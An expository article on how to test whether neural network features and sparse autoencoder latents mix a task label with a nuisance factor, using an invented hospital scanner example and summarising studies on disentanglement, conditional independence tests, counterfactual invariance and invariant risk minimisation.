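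A linear regression from the two entangled codes to the true factors removed much of the entanglement. Fitting it with 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it to 0.15. This correction failed in some settings, for instance when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

Träuble and colleagues also trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without telling the model which one. These models often reached a perfect disentanglement score, however strong the correlation. In a hospital, such pairs could come from scanning the same patient on both machines within an hour. Pairs that differ only in a factor like the patient's sex seem harder to obtain.

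### Nuisance information that doesn't help

Mixing can also occur without correlation. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can learn background features that have no relationship with the label. The paper analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. In its model of the data, core features determine the label perfectly, background features are independent of it, and the two occupy perpendicular directions, so nothing in the data forces the network to mix them.

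The mixing comes from the way neurons specialise. Early in training, chance makes some neurons fire more for one class than for the other, and training then amplifies the difference. For a neuron that favours sick patients, the push on its weight for a background feature of strength z is proportional to

E[(1{sick} − 1{healthy}) · 1{neuron fires} · z]

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the patients are sick, the background has an average strength of 0.5 in both groups, and the neuron fires for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If firing doesn't otherwise depend on the background, the push is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.20. The neuron adds background to its weights simply because the background is present when it fires. If it fired equally often for both groups, the two terms would cancel. Zhang and colleagues proved that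 they do cancel in a linear network, where no neuron switches off.

The contaminated network makes almost no errors on data like its training data, but fails when the background changes enough to push its neurons below zero. The proof uses a harsh change, in which background strengths that were positive in training all turn negative, and a milder change might do little harm.

The evidence from deep networks is more suggestive than conclusive. The researchers trained one network on small photographs and another on the same photographs padded with red pixels unrelated to the label. Pictures of what the two networks' features respond to differed clearly in colour. The researchers also trained new networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, a model that performs well on unfamiliar images. On several sets of such images, the copies closed only about half the gap in robustness between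 ordinary networks and CLIP. Spurious correlations inherited from CLIP wouldn't explain the remaining gap, since they should affect CLIP too. Contamination could explain it, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Randomly assigning the hospital's patients to scanners might therefore not be enough. It would make Y and Z uncorrelated, but a disease detector could still learn to respond to portable-style contrast.

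### More features than neurons

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. They can do this by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions 120 degrees apart. Measuring along one of them then picks up −0.5 times the strength of each of the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller, and they cause little trouble if few concepts are active at once. But a single neuron contributes to many directions, so it may respond to disease, scanner and much else even if each has its own direction.

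Sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover those directions, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that they can introduce new mixing instead. The cause is the L0 setting, the average number of latents active on an input. Researchers often choose it by preference, trading simpler descriptions against more accurate ones.

To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five known features, f₀ to f₄, on perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. Feature f₀ was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. A sparse autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then started a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained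 a positive component of f₀, but no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, the f₀ component was negative too.

A simplified calculation explains the pattern. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1, and f₀ is active 40% of the time overall, 60% when f₁ is active and 27% when it isn't. In the extreme case where the autoencoder has no room for a latent for f₀, its best estimate of f₀ from f₁ is 0.60 when f₁ is active and 0.27 when it isn't. The autoencoder can produce this estimate by adding 0.27 of f₀'s direction to every reconstruction and another 0.33 to the latent for f₁. This reduces the average squared error on f₀ from 0.240 to 0.213. If the two features were unrelated, the best estimate would be 0.40 in both cases, and mixing wouldn't reduce the error.

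Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether latents mix features. In a test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited L0, the average number of active latents per input, to 5. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one with the correct features and the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

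In two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the best L0 (the number of active latents) seemed to be around 200. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100, even on larger models. The estimate is indirect because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is based on how much the latents' directions overlap and how well small groups of latents predict known properties of the text. Still, it gives auditors a reason to check L0 before attributing a mixed latent to the network.

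### Latents that stand for combinations

Pressure to use few latents can also produce features like C. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) uses coloured shapes to illustrate the problem. If red things are often triangles, an autoencoder can save a latent by using one for "red triangle" instead of activating "red" and "triangle" together.

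In the hospital example, a sparse autoencoder can activate fewer latents per image by combining disease and scanner type. Suppose the network has no feature C and stores disease and scanner type on two perpendicular directions. With one latent for each, the autoencoder would activate each latent on 500 of the 1,000 X-rays, an average of 1.0 active latents per image. A dictionary could instead have three latents, for disease on a fixed machine, no disease on a portable machine, and disease on a portable machine. At most one would be active on any image, and none would be active for the 400 healthy patients on fixed machines, so the average would be 0.6.

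Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. A penalty on the total size of the latents also favours the second. Its combined latent needs a value of √2 to cover both directions, so the average total is (400 × 1.41 + 200)/1,000, or 0.77, compared with 1.00 for the first. Training therefore favours the mixed version if the dictionary has room for a third latent.

The combined latent fires for the same 400 patients as C. An auditor who found it might conclude that the network mixes disease with scanner, when it actually represents them separately. The other two latents would also be misleading. The one that looks like a disease detector would not fire for 400 of the 500 sick patients. Martin-Linares and Ling describe a similar failure called absorption, in which a latent for numbers stops firing on dates once a separate latent for dates exists. They also cite evidence that many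 latents are approximately mixtures of a few more basic ones, so such combinations don't seem to be rare.

### How much mixing researchers have measured

Much of the evidence about image networks comes from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting bird photographs onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested whether individual neurons separate bird from background. They scored each neuron by how much more strongly it depended on an average bird pixel than on an average background pixel, then trained linear classifiers on only the highest-scoring neurons.

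Darbinyan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on all 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's representation classified 60.2% of its worst group correctly, while one trained on the best 100 neurons reached 67.7%. So some neurons carried more information about the bird than others. The advantage disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the representation before choosing neurons, which suggests that the separation was specific to the original neurons. RegNetY gave similar results. But with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, choosing neurons this way made the classifier worse. The researchers concluded that DINOv2's neurons were probably neither purely spurious nor purely core.

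Even when individual neurons mix bird and background information, some directions in the representation can still separate the two. The team used labels for both bird and background to train a linear transformation that gathered bird information into one part of the representation. With ResNet-50, a classifier using 20 directions from that part correctly classified 81.7% of its worst group, close to the 82.9% for classifiers trained on images with balanced backgrounds. Most of the mixing in this network therefore depended on which directions were examined.

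Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, compared ResNet18, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Convolutional networks start by processing small neighbourhoods of an image, while transformers can relate distant regions from the first layer. One of their datasets contains photographs of skin lesions. Coloured calibration patches appear in nearly half the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron, they made a heatmap of the image regions that drove it and calculated what share of the most active area fell on the patch. They averaged this "spurious score" over 50 images and treated scores below 0.2 as low and above 0.7 as high.

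In ResNet18 the scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.8 and averaged 0.40. Neurons with the lowest scores consistently responded to the lesion and those with the highest to the patch, while those in the middle switched between the two from image to image. The transformer's average was only 0.23 because its neurons' heatmaps were spread over the whole image and only a small part of each could fall on the patch. Yet the transformer relied on the patch more than ResNet18 did. When the researchers inserted patches into malignant images, it classified 16% of them correctly, compared with 37% for ResNet18. A low score can therefore mean either that a neuron doesn't respond to the nuisance factor or that its heatmap is spread out.

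Le and colleagues also searched for the connections in ResNet18 that encoded the patch and removed them. Accuracy on malignant images without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, which they took as a sign that the same connections also carried information about malignancy. But the drop could instead reflect the loss of a shortcut. Only benign training images had patches, so the absence of a patch was itself evidence of malignancy, which a network can't use if it can't detect patches.

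Müller and Berens (2026) measured mixing more directly in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans, choosing the training images so that 95% followed a link between the label and a nuisance factor. Each network ended in four numbers, two for predicting the label and two for predicting the nuisance factor. They then tried to predict the nuisance factor from the two label numbers, using test images where label and nuisance were unrelated. An accuracy of 50% would mean the label numbers contained no detectable trace of the nuisance factor.

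| Training method | Digits (stroke thickness) | Chest X-rays (patient's sex) | Eye scans (artificial noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalanced data | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalanced data | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information penalty | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty and rebalanced data | 98% | 60% | 96% |

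After ordinary training on chest X-rays, the two numbers meant for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, predicted the patient's sex with 85% accuracy and the effusion itself with only 68%. Penalties on distance correlation or mutual information, two measures that are zero only when quantities are independent, could remove nearly all of the information about sex, although distance correlation also needed rebalanced data. The penalty on maximum mean discrepancy did badly, judging by its formula, probably because it pushes the two pairs of numbers towards having the same distribution. Two identical pairs would meet that condition without being independent.

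Rebalancing repeats the rarer combinations of label and nuisance during training until the two are no longer linked. On chest X-rays, it raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 on a test set that reversed the link between sex and effusion, close to the best methods' 0.85. But the label numbers still predicted sex with 67% accuracy, so good performance on a changed population doesn't show that a network's features are free of nuisance information. The conditions were deliberately severe, with a very strong correlation and only four numbers to hold all the information, so these percentages are weak evidence of how mixed the features are in a typical medical network.

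### Features whose status depends on the class

A feature can also receive conflicting labels without being mixed. The mountain neuron that Singla and colleagues described responds in the same way to volcanoes and ski slopes, so looking for a hidden second component in it would be a mistake. In a network with 1,000 classes, one neuron may need different labels for different classes.

For each class, the researchers tested the five neurons that best predicted it. They found at least one spurious neuron for 357 of the 1,000 classes, and for 15 classes all five were spurious. Even these labels can be too simple. For example, a flame isn't part of a matchstick, but it may be the best evidence of one when its glare hides everything else.

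Singla and colleagues also asked workers whether each neuron responded to the same visual attribute across a larger set of images. A majority agreed that it did for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so some neurons labelled spurious may have responded to several things. The highlighted regions for a spurious feature also sometimes covered much of the object, which suggests the same.

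### Are most features mixed?

None of these studies establishes that most features are mixed. Le and colleagues come closest, reporting "a large proportion" of neurons with middling scores, but they give no figure and warn that their heatmap method may partly explain the result.

Most features almost certainly mix task and nuisance information if any response to the nuisance factor counts as mixing, because correlated data, superposition and contamination together give nearly every neuron some such response. Auditors usually want to know about responses large enough to matter, and the share of mixed features then depends on the cut-off they choose.

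Whether a feature counts as mixed also depends on the measure. A, B and C would all count as mixed under a test based on correlation. If we instead change the scanner while holding the disease fixed, and then do the reverse, only C responds to both changes.

The choice of unit matters just as much. Many neurons in ResNet-50 respond to both bird and background, but a linear transformation separates most of the information. With sparse autoencoders, the share of mixed latents can change from none to all even though the network stays the same. If the hospital's network stores disease and scanner on separate directions, a dictionary with one latent for each has no mixed latents. The dictionary of combinations has a lower training loss, but all three of its latents are mixed.

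## Testing whether a feature depends on a nuisance factor

After choosing which neurons, directions or latents to examine, an auditor has to find out which of them depend on the nuisance factor. The simplest test is to correlate each feature with Z, but in the invented hospital all three features correlate with Z, even A, which tracks only the disease. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore considers plain correlation insufficient for judging whether a model is biased.

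Plain correlation can also miss a dependence. A fourth feature, D, might fire for sick patients on portable machines and for healthy patients on fixed ones. It fires for 80% of the patients on each type of machine, so its correlation with machine type is zero, even though moving any patient to the other type would change whether it fires.

Partial correlation tries to subtract the part of the link that runs through the label. For a feature F, it is

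r(F,Z | Y) = (r_FZ − r_FY r_YZ) / √((1 − r_FY²)(1 − r_YZ²))

The partial correlation is (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.64 = 1.00 for B and 0.327 / 0.462 = 0.71 for C. For A, the numerator and denominator are both zero, because A doesn't vary among patients with the same disease status. If A made occasional errors unrelated to the scanner, its partial correlation would be zero, so A passes.

D also passes, even though it depends on portable scanning. It rises with portable scanning among sick patients and falls among healthy ones, and partial correlation averages the two effects. The method can also find bias where there is none. In Spisak's simulations of 1,000 cases, a rank-based version too often reported bias in models that ignored the nuisance factor, even when the data departed only slightly from a normal distribution.

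### Comparing patients with the same disease status

A safer test compares the two scanners separately among sick and healthy patients. A feature F passes if its values have the same distribution on both scanners within each group, written F ⊥ Z | Y, where Z is the scanner and Y is whether the patient is sick. The table shows the share of patients for whom each feature fires.

| Feature | Sick, portable | Sick, fixed | Healthy, portable | Healthy, fixed |
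|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A passes in both groups, while B and D fail in both. C fails only among sick people, so an auditor who compared scanners using only healthy volunteers would conclude that C doesn't respond to the scanner.

The auditor needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. To estimate this, Spisak shuffles the nuisance factor while preserving its link with the label. In the hospital example, that means shuffling the scanner types among the sick patients and, separately, among the healthy ones. The shuffled types are as strongly related to disease as the real ones, but they can't have affected the image. The auditor computes R², here the squared correlation, between the feature and the real scanner types, then repeats the calculation for 1,000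 shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose R² is at least as high as the real one.

For A, R² is 0.36 with the real scanner types and 0.36 in every shuffle, so the p-value is 1. For B, it is 1.00 with the real types and about 0.13 in a typical shuffle. For C, it is 0.67 with the real types and about 0.24 in a typical shuffle. If the label is a number rather than a category, Spisak first fits a smooth curve that predicts the nuisance factor from the label, then favours shuffles consistent with that curve.

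Spisak applied the test to models that make predictions from brain scans. One model predicted the intelligence-test scores of 999 people. The stage of the study when each person was scanned explained 3.2% of the variation in the real scores but 7.1% of the variation in the predictions, and the test detected bias. Another model predicted autism diagnoses for 866 people scanned at many imaging centres. A standard correction reduced the R² between centre and prediction from 0.169 to 0.05, but the test still detected bias (p = 0.009).

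In simulations with 1,000 cases, the test detected a nuisance factor that accounted for about 4% of the variation in predictions at least 94% of the time. With 50 cases, it could miss a factor that accounted for 12% of the variation up to half the time. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't depend on the nuisance factor.

Reversing the comparison shows whether a feature carries any information about the disease once we know the scanner. Of the original three features, only A and C do. C is therefore the only one of the three that depends on each factor when the other is held fixed.

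Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, propose graded measures for such comparisons. They have brain activity in mind, but the formulas work equally well for a network's features:

Sensitivity = I(F; Y) / H(Y)

Specificity = I(F; Y) / H(F)

Invariance = 1 − I(F; Z | Y) / H(F | Y)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Sensitivity is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the disease that the feature removes. In medicine, the term instead means the share of sick patients that a test catches. Specificity is the share of the feature's variation that the disease explains. Invariance is 1 if the scanner explains none of the feature's variation that remains once the disease is fixed, and 0 if it explains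 all of it. Pohl and colleagues also define a conditional sensitivity, I(F; Y | Z) / H(Y | Z), which holds the scanner fixed.

| Feature | Sensitivity to disease | Specificity to disease | Invariance to scanner | Sensitivity with scanner fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

(A's invariance is again 0/0, which the table counts as 1.) The last two columns separate all three features, which the plain correlations couldn't do. But C's invariance is as low as B's, so an auditor who reports only the summary figure would miss that the scanner has no effect on C among healthy patients.

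### Graded features and kernel measures

Most real features take graded values, and a feature can have the same average on two types of scanner but different distributions. Suppose a feature always equals 1 on fixed scanners and is equally likely to be 0 or 2 on portable ones. Its correlation with scanner type is zero, but anyone who saw its value could tell which type took the image.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) picks up such differences. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two values are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. If u and u′ are random values of the feature on portable machines, and v and v′ are random values on fixed machines, then

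MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

We add the average similarity between two values from portable machines to the average similarity between two values from fixed machines, then subtract twice the average similarity between one value from each. With this kernel, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, with ℓ = 1, the result is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35.

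Veitch and colleagues hold a yes-or-no label fixed by computing the MMD between the two values of Z separately for each value of the label, then adding the results. For features that are either on or off, this is equivalent to comparing firing rates, so the conclusions about A, B, C and D are the same as before.

Holding the label fixed is much harder when the label is continuous, such as a severity score measured to many decimal places, because no two patients will have exactly the same score. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, cite a proof that any test that keeps its false-positive rate to 5% for every continuous distribution will detect a real dependence no more than 5% of the time.

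Practical tests therefore have to assume that the feature and the nuisance factor change fairly smoothly with the label. One widely used method comes from Zhang (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*. In the version that He and colleagues analyse, it predicts the feature and the nuisance factor from the label, then checks whether the prediction errors vary together. More formally, F and Z are independent given Y if

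E[ w(Y) · (f(F) − E[f(F) | Y]) · (g(Z) − E[g(Z) | Y]) ] = 0

for all suitable functions f, g and w. The weight w determines which patients count most. If w is 1 for everyone, and f and g leave F and Z unchanged, the contributions from sick and healthy patients cancel for feature D. With a weight of 1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy, they add up and reveal the dependence.

He et al. found that false positives come from errors in the predictions. In an extreme example, the feature and the nuisance factor each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Y plus random noise. They look strongly related, and no realistic method would discover that Y fully explains the relationship. Ordinary prediction errors are less extreme but also cause false positives. Choosing w well makes the test better at finding real dependence, but it can also increase false positives. When the label has only a few values,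 comparing groups directly avoids these problems.

### The right test depends on what causes what

Holding the disease fixed has been the right choice so far because the disease causes the image. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant prediction, one that would stay the same if the nuisance factor changed, must meet different conditions depending on how the data arose.

| How the data arose | Condition that an invariant prediction meets |
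|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| The input causes the label; a common cause may link Y and Z, but selection does not | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The input causes the label; selection may link Y and Z, but a common cause does not, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

A feature is also a function of the input, so the same conditions apply to it. In the hospital example, a test that required plain independence would reject A, which fires for 80% of patients scanned on portable machines and 20% of those scanned on fixed ones, and would accept D, which depends on the scanner for every patient.

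When the image causes the label, holding the label fixed can lead to the opposite mistake, making a good feature look spurious. Suppose the label is now a radiologist's report, and half of the 500 patients on each type of machine have a hazy lung. The radiologist reports disease in every patient with haze, and also in 125 frail patients without haze because their notes look worrying. The hospital scans frail patients on portable machines. A feature that detects haze fires for half the patients on each type of machine, so it passes the plain test, which is the right one here. But among patients with a positive report, it fires for 67% of those on portable machines and 100% of those on fixed ones, so it fails the test that holds the report fixed.

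Veitch and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch by training language models with an MMD penalty. They altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews to carry information about an artificial nuisance factor. Reviewers write the text to explain their score, so the label causes the input and the conditional penalty is the right one. With that penalty, switching the altered words changed only 1.4% of the predicted labels. The best result with the plain penalty was 2.8%, and a plain penalty strong enough to make the model stable also made it much less accurate. In another experiment, the models predicted whether a product was tagged "Clothing", with the review's sentiment as the nuisance factor, and the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives.

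When the disease causes the image, matching patients removes the conflict between the two tests. If we keep 100 patients from each of the four groups, disease and scanner are no longer related, and A fires for half the patients on each scanner, so it passes both tests. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) uses the causal graph to check whether such an adjustment worked. After successful matching, the nuisance factor should be independent of the label, but the other associations the graph predicts should still appear in the data.

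### Passing a test does not establish invariance

Even the right test compares groups of patients, whereas invariance concerns what would happen to each patient on the other machine. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that a feature can pass such a test without being invariant. Suppose a feature fires for half of the sick patients on portable machines and half of those on fixed machines. It might fire for the same half of patients whichever machine they use. Or it might fire for one half only on a portable machine and for the other half only on a fixed machine. Switching machines would change the feature for no patient in the first case and for every patient in the second, but both cases produce the same data and pass the same tests.

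Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts any lower bound on the share of cases that would stay the same. We can get a bound by also using the feature's firing rate. If the sick patients on the two machines are otherwise alike and the feature fires for a share p of each group, their formula implies that at least |1 − 2p| of these patients would keep the same value. The bound is weakest for features that fire about half the time within a group. It is 0% when p is 0.5, 80% when p is 0.9, and 100% for A, which fires for every sick patient and no healthy one.

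Fawkes and Evans also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function can be exactly invariant to a nuisance factor only if it ignores every input that the factor affects. If the scanner affects every pixel of an X-ray, only a constant feature would be exactly invariant. This result seems less worrying for auditors because even a feature that changed for only one patient in a million would not be exactly invariant.

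Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They could check invariance directly only because they had altered the words themselves and could switch them back. To run the same check, a hospital would need to scan some patients on both machines. A similar gap exists when researchers intervene on the network instead of the input. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that association scores, including significance tests, generally don't determine how changing a latent would affect a model's output.

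### Omitted variables and unreliable records

Holding the label fixed helps only if the auditor has measured the relevant variables. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain response that seems to represent how ripe an apple is. In a variety where red apples tend to be ripe and green ones tend not to be, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Testing a variety that can be green when ripe reveals the mistake. Among apples of the same colour, the response carries no information about ripeness, but among equally ripe apples, it still depends on colour. Similarly, if the hospital hadn't recorded the scanner type, B would look like a disease detector that is right for 800 of the 1,000 patients.

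An omitted variable can also make a legitimate feature look spurious. Suppose 60% of the sick patients on portable machines have severe disease, compared with 10% of those on fixed machines, because the sickest patients can't leave their beds. Among sick patients, a feature that detects severe disease will then fire six times as often on portable machines, even if the machine has no effect on the feature. Comparing only sick patients doesn't remove this difference, because the group includes both mild and severe cases. Veitch and colleagues admit that their method is too conservative when a common cause like this links the nuisance factor to a part of the input that the factor doesn't affect.

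Errors in the records have similar effects. Suppose the hospital recorded the wrong scanner type for a random 20% of patients. Among the sick, B would fire for 94% of those listed under portable scanners and 50% of those listed under fixed ones, so its dependence on the scanner would look less than half as strong as it is. Worse, among patients listed under portable scanners, B would fire for 94% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, so it would seem to carry information about the disease that the scanner doesn't explain.

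Errors in the label are just as harmful. If a random 10% of diagnoses were wrong, A would fire for 97% of the supposedly sick patients on portable machines and 69% of those on fixed ones, so it would fail the test despite being a perfect disease detector. Labels taken from radiology reports contain errors, so a small difference within groups shouldn't be enough to reject a feature. Nuisance factors are often approximate too. For example, Veitch and colleagues use a review's star rating to stand for its sentiment.

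### Testing hundreds of latents

To limit chance hits when testing many latents, researchers often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all the hits they report. Enkhbayar used a method called knockoffs, which compares each latent with a decoy, and selected 129 of 512 latents as related to the sentiment of film reviews.

1. Record the values of the 512 latents on 4,096 sentences from film reviews.
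2. For each latent, generate a decoy column of random numbers that has the same correlations with the other latents as the real one. Use no sentiment labels in this step, so that the decoys carry no information of their own about sentiment.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. Score each latent as Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, the size of its own weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.
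5. Choose the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of latents with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and select every latent that scores at least t.

If a latent adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other latents provide, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. We can therefore estimate how many of the very positive scores are due to chance by counting the very negative ones. The threshold was 0.158. With 129 latents selected, at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower. The selected latents averaged 0.363 and the others 0.011.

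The 10% guarantee depends on the decoys being realistic. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. The false discovery rate could therefore be higher than 10%.

A latent can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because another latent duplicates it, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 latents below the threshold carry no signal does not follow. The method also relies on chance producing some negative scores, so Enkhbayar's suggestion that the most negative scores reveal misleading features does not follow either.

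To look for nuisance features instead, an auditor could replace sentiment with scanner type and run the procedure separately on sick and healthy patients. A false discovery would then be a latent that the auditor flags as scanner-dependent when it isn't. Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't limit how many scanner-dependent latents the procedure misses, which is usually the greater worry.

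### A worked example with neutrinos

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. The model estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice. The detector marks some light pulses as "auxiliary" because it didn't fully digitise them, and these are more likely to be noise. The team looked among a sparse autoencoder's 1,024 latents for the ones that distinguish clean events, which have few auxiliary pulses, from noisy events, which consist mostly of them. Noisy events also tend to be dimmer, so a latent that responds to brightness could easily be mistaken for one that responds to cleanness.

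They fixed their criteria in advance and searched for candidates in about 70,000 simulated events, keeping about 60,000 others for confirmation. To count as a main candidate, a latent needed an AUC of at least 0.75 for telling the two kinds of event apart. It also had to remain selective after the researchers matched clean and noisy events on nuisance variables: the number of pulses, the total light, the number of non-auxiliary pulses and the two angles of the neutrino's direction. These were some of the results from the search:

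| Latent | Responds to | AUC | Lowest AUC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean events | 0.91 | 0.82 | Accepted |
| 1006 | Clean events | 0.70 | 0.70 | Kept as secondary |
| 751 | Clean events | 0.63 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| 946 | Clean events | 0.60 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| 195 | Noisy events | 0.83 | 0.83 | Accepted |

Latent 946 shows why judging a latent by its strongest activations can mislead. Clean events were 15 times as common among its top 1% of activations as in the data overall, but after matching, the latent was barely better than guessing at identifying them. Also, 207 latents rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, but none survived matching.

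On the events kept for confirmation, latent 640 scored 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. Among clean events only, it also separated bright events from dim ones, with an AUC of 0.82. Like C, it responds to each property when the other is held fixed, so the researchers described it as a detector of "bright-clean" events rather than clean events in general.

The evidence for latent 195 is less complete. The researchers couldn't match events on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because that number almost determines whether an event is clean or noisy, which left no comparable pairs. The same would happen in a hospital that scanned every sick patient on a portable machine and every healthy one on a fixed machine.

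Matching can't show how a latent would respond if the event itself changed, so the researchers also edited the events. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses lowered latent 640 and raised latent 195, as the latents' descriptions predict. This is evidence that both latents respond to auxiliary pulses, though the auxiliary mark is only a rough guide to which pulses are noise.

Finally, they trained three more autoencoders on the same model and repeated the search. Latent 640 had a counterpart in all three, and it passed every matching check in two of them. Latent 195 had a weaker counterpart in two, which failed at least one check each time, and no counterpart in the third.

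## Testing whether a feature's predictive value holds across datasets

Auditors often lack a record of which scanner was used for each patient, so they cannot compare patients across scanners. A second family of tests needs only data from several environments. These are datasets, sites or periods in which the link between the nuisance factor and the label may differ. A feature passes if it predicts the label in the same way in every environment.

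Suppose a second hospital assigns scanners without regard to disease, so each of the four groups has 250 patients. The table shows the share of patients who are sick when a feature fires and when it doesn't.

| Feature | Fires, first hospital | Fires, second hospital | Silent, first hospital | Silent, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
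| C | 100% | 100% | 17% | 33% |

A passes and B fails, and the auditor can tell this without scanner records. C partly fails. In both hospitals, patients whose images activate C are sick, but an inactive C is weaker evidence of health in the second hospital, where more of the sick patients are scanned on fixed machines. An auditor who looked only at the images that activate C would pass it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

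*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this idea into a training method, usually called IRM. Its example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in photographs from another, 90% do. If we shuffle the two sets together, as is common practice, the network may learn to recognise grass, but if we keep them apart, we can see that the link between cows and grass varies.

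IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. For the usual measures of error, this means that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

is the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in all of them. The table above checks this condition for A, B and C.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If we predict Y from X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both. If we use both inputs, the best coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂, which gives 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training would rely almost entirely on X₂ because it predicts Y more accurately. IRM would use X₁ alone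 because its coefficient is then the same in both environments. It would reject X₂ for being unstable, even though X₂ is causally connected to Y, as a hazy lung is to the disease that produces it.

Finding such a representation exactly is very hard, so in practice researchers minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and Rₑ is its average error in environment e. The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce that error, and λ sets how heavily to penalise a nonzero derivative.

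To try it on the two hospitals, we code disease and scanner as +1 or −1 and predict the disease as 0.3 times the scanner, which is the best multiple for the pooled data. With squared error, the derivative is −0.18 in the first hospital, where a larger multiple would reduce the error, and +0.18 in the second, where the best multiple is zero. The penalty is therefore 0.065λ. If we use A as the prediction instead, both derivatives are zero.

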